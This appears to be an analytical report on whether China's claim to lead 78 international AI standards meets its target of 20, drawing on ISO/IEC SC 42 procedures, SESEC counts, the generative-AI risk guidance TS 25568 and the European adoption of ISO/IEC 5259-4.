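SAMR announced on 24 November 2026 that China was leading work on 78 international AI standards (Wang, 2026, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*). The target of 20 international standards looks easy to meet on this figure. But the 78 include unfinished projects, and the target requires only that China "participate", so whether the two can be compared depends on how far each project has got and what China does in it.

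### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. China's member is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, and its AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC SC 42, writes most of the general international standards on AI. The similarly named SAC/SC42 is its Chinese counterpart.

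ISO numbers the main stages of a project in tens:

- Proposal (10): a national member usually proposes the project, and the committee's members vote on whether to start it.
- Preparation (20): experts in a working group write working drafts.
- Committee (30): national members comment on a committee draft.
- Enquiry (40): national members vote on a draft international standard.
- Approval (50): they may vote again on a final draft.
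- Publication (60).

According to BIS, India's national standards body, individual experts write the working drafts, but countries respond to later drafts through national "mirror" committees. No country can pass a standard alone, because at the main vote two thirds of the participating members who vote must be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.

SC 42 also publishes technical specifications, which cover subjects that are still developing, and technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. Official counts usually include all of these as "standards", much as Chinese officials call GB/Z documents standards.

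A country can be involved in several ways, and they differ a lot in influence:

- Registering an expert gives a country access to a group's drafts and meetings, but the expert may contribute nothing.
- Taking part means commenting, supplying text or voting.
- Leading a project means editing the text and working through other countries' comments. The leader has a lot of say over the structure and the first draft.
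- Convening a working group means running its meetings, often for many projects at once. Convenors are supposed to be neutral.

### The figures of November 2026

Of the 78 projects, 29 are for general AI standards on subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and safety. The other 49 are for particular industries and settings, such as manufacturing, logistics, water supply and cities. Wang reported that 15 Chinese technical bodies lead these 49, but 付 wrote that the bodies "promote" (推动) them and used "lead" (牵头) only for the 29. So the evidence that China leads all 78 is a little weaker than the headline suggests.

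Neither report lists the 78 or breaks them down by stage. *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (Kong, 2026), an article in the overseas edition of People's Daily, reports examples from SAMR's Sun Wei that range from finished standards to new projects. ISO and IEC have published standards on city information models and smart water management, as well as the first part of a series on predictive maintenance, which uses AI to anticipate equipment failures. A standard on AI in city operations, which involves experts from 16 countries, and a guide to smart warehousing have only reached project approval.

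China has nearly 400 registered experts in AI work at ISO and IEC, and 155 registrations in SC 42. An expert who joins three working groups counts as three registrations (the Chinese unit is 人次), so the 155 figure is consistent with the "over 100" Chinese experts that SESEC recorded in SC 42 in December 2025.

Sun also said that two Chinese experts convene working groups, or 40% of the total. The 40% is based on SC 42's five main working groups, and the two experts convene those on data and computational methods. SESEC counted six more groups that SC 42 runs jointly with other committees and named no Chinese convenor for any of them, so China's share of all 11 would be 18%. China's share has grown since November 2024, when the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), listed only one Chinese convenor and an American ran the data group.

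These 78 projects are separate from the 78 national standards that officials are having translated.

### The eleven projects in SC 42

SESEC's December 2025 report is more useful for checking dates because it gives titles. It lists six documents that Chinese experts had led to publication in SC 42:

| Document | Subject | Published | After the guidelines appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24372 | Computational approaches for AI | 2021 | No |
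| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well models classify | 2022 | No |
| ISO/IEC 5392 | Architecture of knowledge engineering | March 2024 | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | April 2024 | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 17903 | Computing devices for machine learning | 2024, probably before July | Probably not |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Process for ensuring data quality | July 2024 | Yes |

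The months in the third and fourth rows come from ISO's pages for ISO/IEC's *Reference architecture of knowledge engineering* (2024) and *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The date of TR 17903 is less certain. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, an online catalogue that seems to run from newest to oldest, lists it between TS 8200 and the July 2024 data quality standards.

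Only one of the six standards certainly appeared after the government posted the guidelines on 2 July 2024. The Estonian standards body lists ISO/IEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) as published on 15 July, 13 days later. The guidelines can't have prompted it, because SC 42 approved the project in October 2020. SC 42 approved ISO/IEC 5392 at the same meeting, and that standard took about three and a half years. At that pace, a project that began when the guidelines appeared would be published around the end of 2027.

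The five projects in development in December 2025 covered a framework for describing models, efficient training, adding knowledge to pretrained models, measuring performance, and risks in generative AI. The project on measuring performance has the same number as TS 4213 and a wider scope, so the 11 entries may cover only ten subjects.

SESEC's total of 11 and SAMR's 78 can both be correct. SESEC counted projects in one subcommittee, SC 42, while SAMR counted projects across ISO and IEC, including 49 industry-specific ones that mostly belong to other committees. It is fairer to compare the 11 with SAMR's 29 general projects, though the figures are eleven months apart and some of the 29 are probably outside SC 42 too. Kong describes several Chinese projects on eye tracking, robot interfaces and emotion recognition that would normally fall to the ISO/IEC subcommittee on user interfaces. Some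 are preliminary projects that China registered in July 2026, while several on emotion recognition have reached the final draft.

### Three ways to count to 20

If taking part in projects is enough, China has met the target. Leading a project counts as taking part, so the 29 general projects would meet the target even without the 49 industry projects. China has probably also taken part in many projects that other countries lead, since it has experts in every SC 42 working group.

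Meeting the target of 20 international standards depends on counting drafts or standards from outside SC 42. SC 42 published 13 documents from July 2024 to April 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue. Even if Chinese experts worked on all 13, China would have been seven short.

The answer is similar if only projects led by China count. The 29 general projects exceed 20 if unfinished work is included, but the 11 that SESEC found in SC 42 fall short.

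The result changes if a standard counts only when China led it and ISO or IEC has published it since July 2024. ISO/IEC 5259-4 is the only document that clearly qualifies. Kong's article gives about four more published examples, but it doesn't date them, and it is debatable whether one of them, a general standard on smart water management, is an AI standard. Even with all of these, the total is about five, far from 20. The list of 78 could contain more, but no one can check unless SAMR publishes it.

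This last reading is stricter than the guidelines' wording. The Chinese text also uses the word "newly" for the domestic target but not for the international one, so an official could even argue for counting older standards.

### The guidance on generative AI risks

Officials have given the most publicity to ISO/IEC TS 25568, a technical specification on addressing risks in generative AI. Xinhua called it the world's first proposed international standard on governing generative AI. SAC proposed it in *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a form dated 8 April 2024 that names An Qing of Alibaba as project leader.

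SAC argued that existing standards left gaps. ISO/IEC 23894 sets out a general process for managing AI risk but does not identify the sources of risk specific to generative AI. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, has no controls for those risks. No ISO standard settled which company should deal with a given risk when one builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells the product. The new document would identify the risks at each stage of a system's life and assign responsibility for them.

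The risks on the form differ from those in GB/T 45654. Unlike that standard, the form mentions weapons, listing easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge as a risk. It also lists false output, manipulation of users who rely too heavily on AI, leaks of sensitive information, and attacks through prompts. The form refers to "unethical contents" and to output that conflicts with regulations, but not to "socialist core values".

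The project is running late. SAC planned to circulate a committee draft in August 2025 and publish in January 2027, about three weeks after the 2026 deadline. Members began voting on the proposal on 30 October 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). The preparatory stage began on 21 July 2025, according to the 2025 entry. Consultation on the committee draft, the latest stage on record, began on 8 May 2026, almost nine months behind plan, according to the 2026 entry. If publication slips by the same amount, it would come in October 2027.

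Chinese experts are also preparing a national standard on the same subject, which was still a proposal when SAC/SC42 discussed it in December 2025, according to SESEC. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international document and had borrowed that document's framework. But one of them said the international document's technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. The national standard would differ too much to count as an adoption of the international one, even in modified form. Many experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national version first, to give China an early advantage in regulating the industry.

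This seems to conflict with a more recent official account. Jia Yijun, an expert at CESI, told Kong that Chinese developers could cite the international guidance directly when they design products, moderate content, evaluate models and check compliance. Both statements could be true if companies use the international text as general guidance and the national one to follow domestic rules. Still, the drafters' plan suggests that China does not expect to govern its own market with the international document it is leading.

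### European use of ISO/IEC 5259-4

CESI's deputy head, Fan Kefeng, said that "relevant EU institutions" had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. The standard describes how an organisation should plan, evaluate and improve the quality of its machine learning data, including how to label training data. It does not prescribe particular tools.

The claim about adoption is largely true. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2025) shows that CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, adopted the text without changes. CEN approved it on 18 May 2025. National standards bodies in 34 countries then had until November 2025 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

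However, CEN and CENELEC are not EU institutions, and their members include bodies from the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. Companies can generally choose whether to follow a European standard. Following one lets them presume that they meet the requirements it covers under the EU's AI Act only if the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's official journal. The European foreword to ISO/IEC 5259-4 does not mention the Act. Adoption by CEN and CENELEC does not make the standard part of the EU's compliance system, though an assessor may well find it useful.

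European bodies often adopt international standards to avoid duplicate work, so adopting one is little evidence of how they view the country that led it. The same European committee had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the risk management standard, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). SC 42 had appointed a German editor for that standard.

### Participation or influence

China's activity may simply reflect the size of its industry. China had more than 6,600 core AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to an MIIT official quoted by Kong, and companies that sell abroad have good reason to help write the rules they will face. Sun said Chinese firms still have trouble with certification in foreign markets. China is also far from dominant in SC 42. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, is due to remain chair until the end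 of 2027, according to ISO. The six documents in SESEC's list equal about 13% of the 45 that SC 42 had published by April 2026, and most deal with technical subjects such as classification tests and computing hardware.

SESEC concluded that China treats AI standards as a core tool of industrial policy, used to build a self-reliant industry at home and influence technical norms abroad. Chinese officials are open about the second aim. 付 described a shift from "active participation" to "taking the lead". *让人工智能标准成为国际合作“通用语言”* (2026), a commentary in People's Daily, argued that international cooperation on AI was moving from technical discussion to deciding how to write the rules.

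China has expanded its role in international standards well beyond AI. From 2020 to 2025, it took on 26 new secretariats in international standards bodies, and its experts became chairs of 30 more committees and leaders of 486 more working groups, according to SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2025). These figures come from a Chinese government briefing. SESEC's summary gives two figures for the number of international standards China led in the period, 1,079 and 532, without explaining the difference.

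China also initiated an ISO committee on innovative logistics and runs its secretariat. More than 30 countries have joined the committee. China is working with Laos and Cambodia on AI standards, and with Russia on methods for testing large models.

The two explanations are compatible, since a government can coordinate companies that would have taken part anyway. The official statements and the growth in leadership posts are good evidence that China wants more influence over the rules. There is much less evidence that it has changed the content of international AI standards to suit its political priorities. TS 25568 is the best available test of this, and the proposal contains little that is distinctively Chinese. The standard's effect may be more commercial than political. Alibaba's project leader needs other countries' support for the text, but writes the first draft, which sets out who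 is responsible when a generative AI system causes harm.
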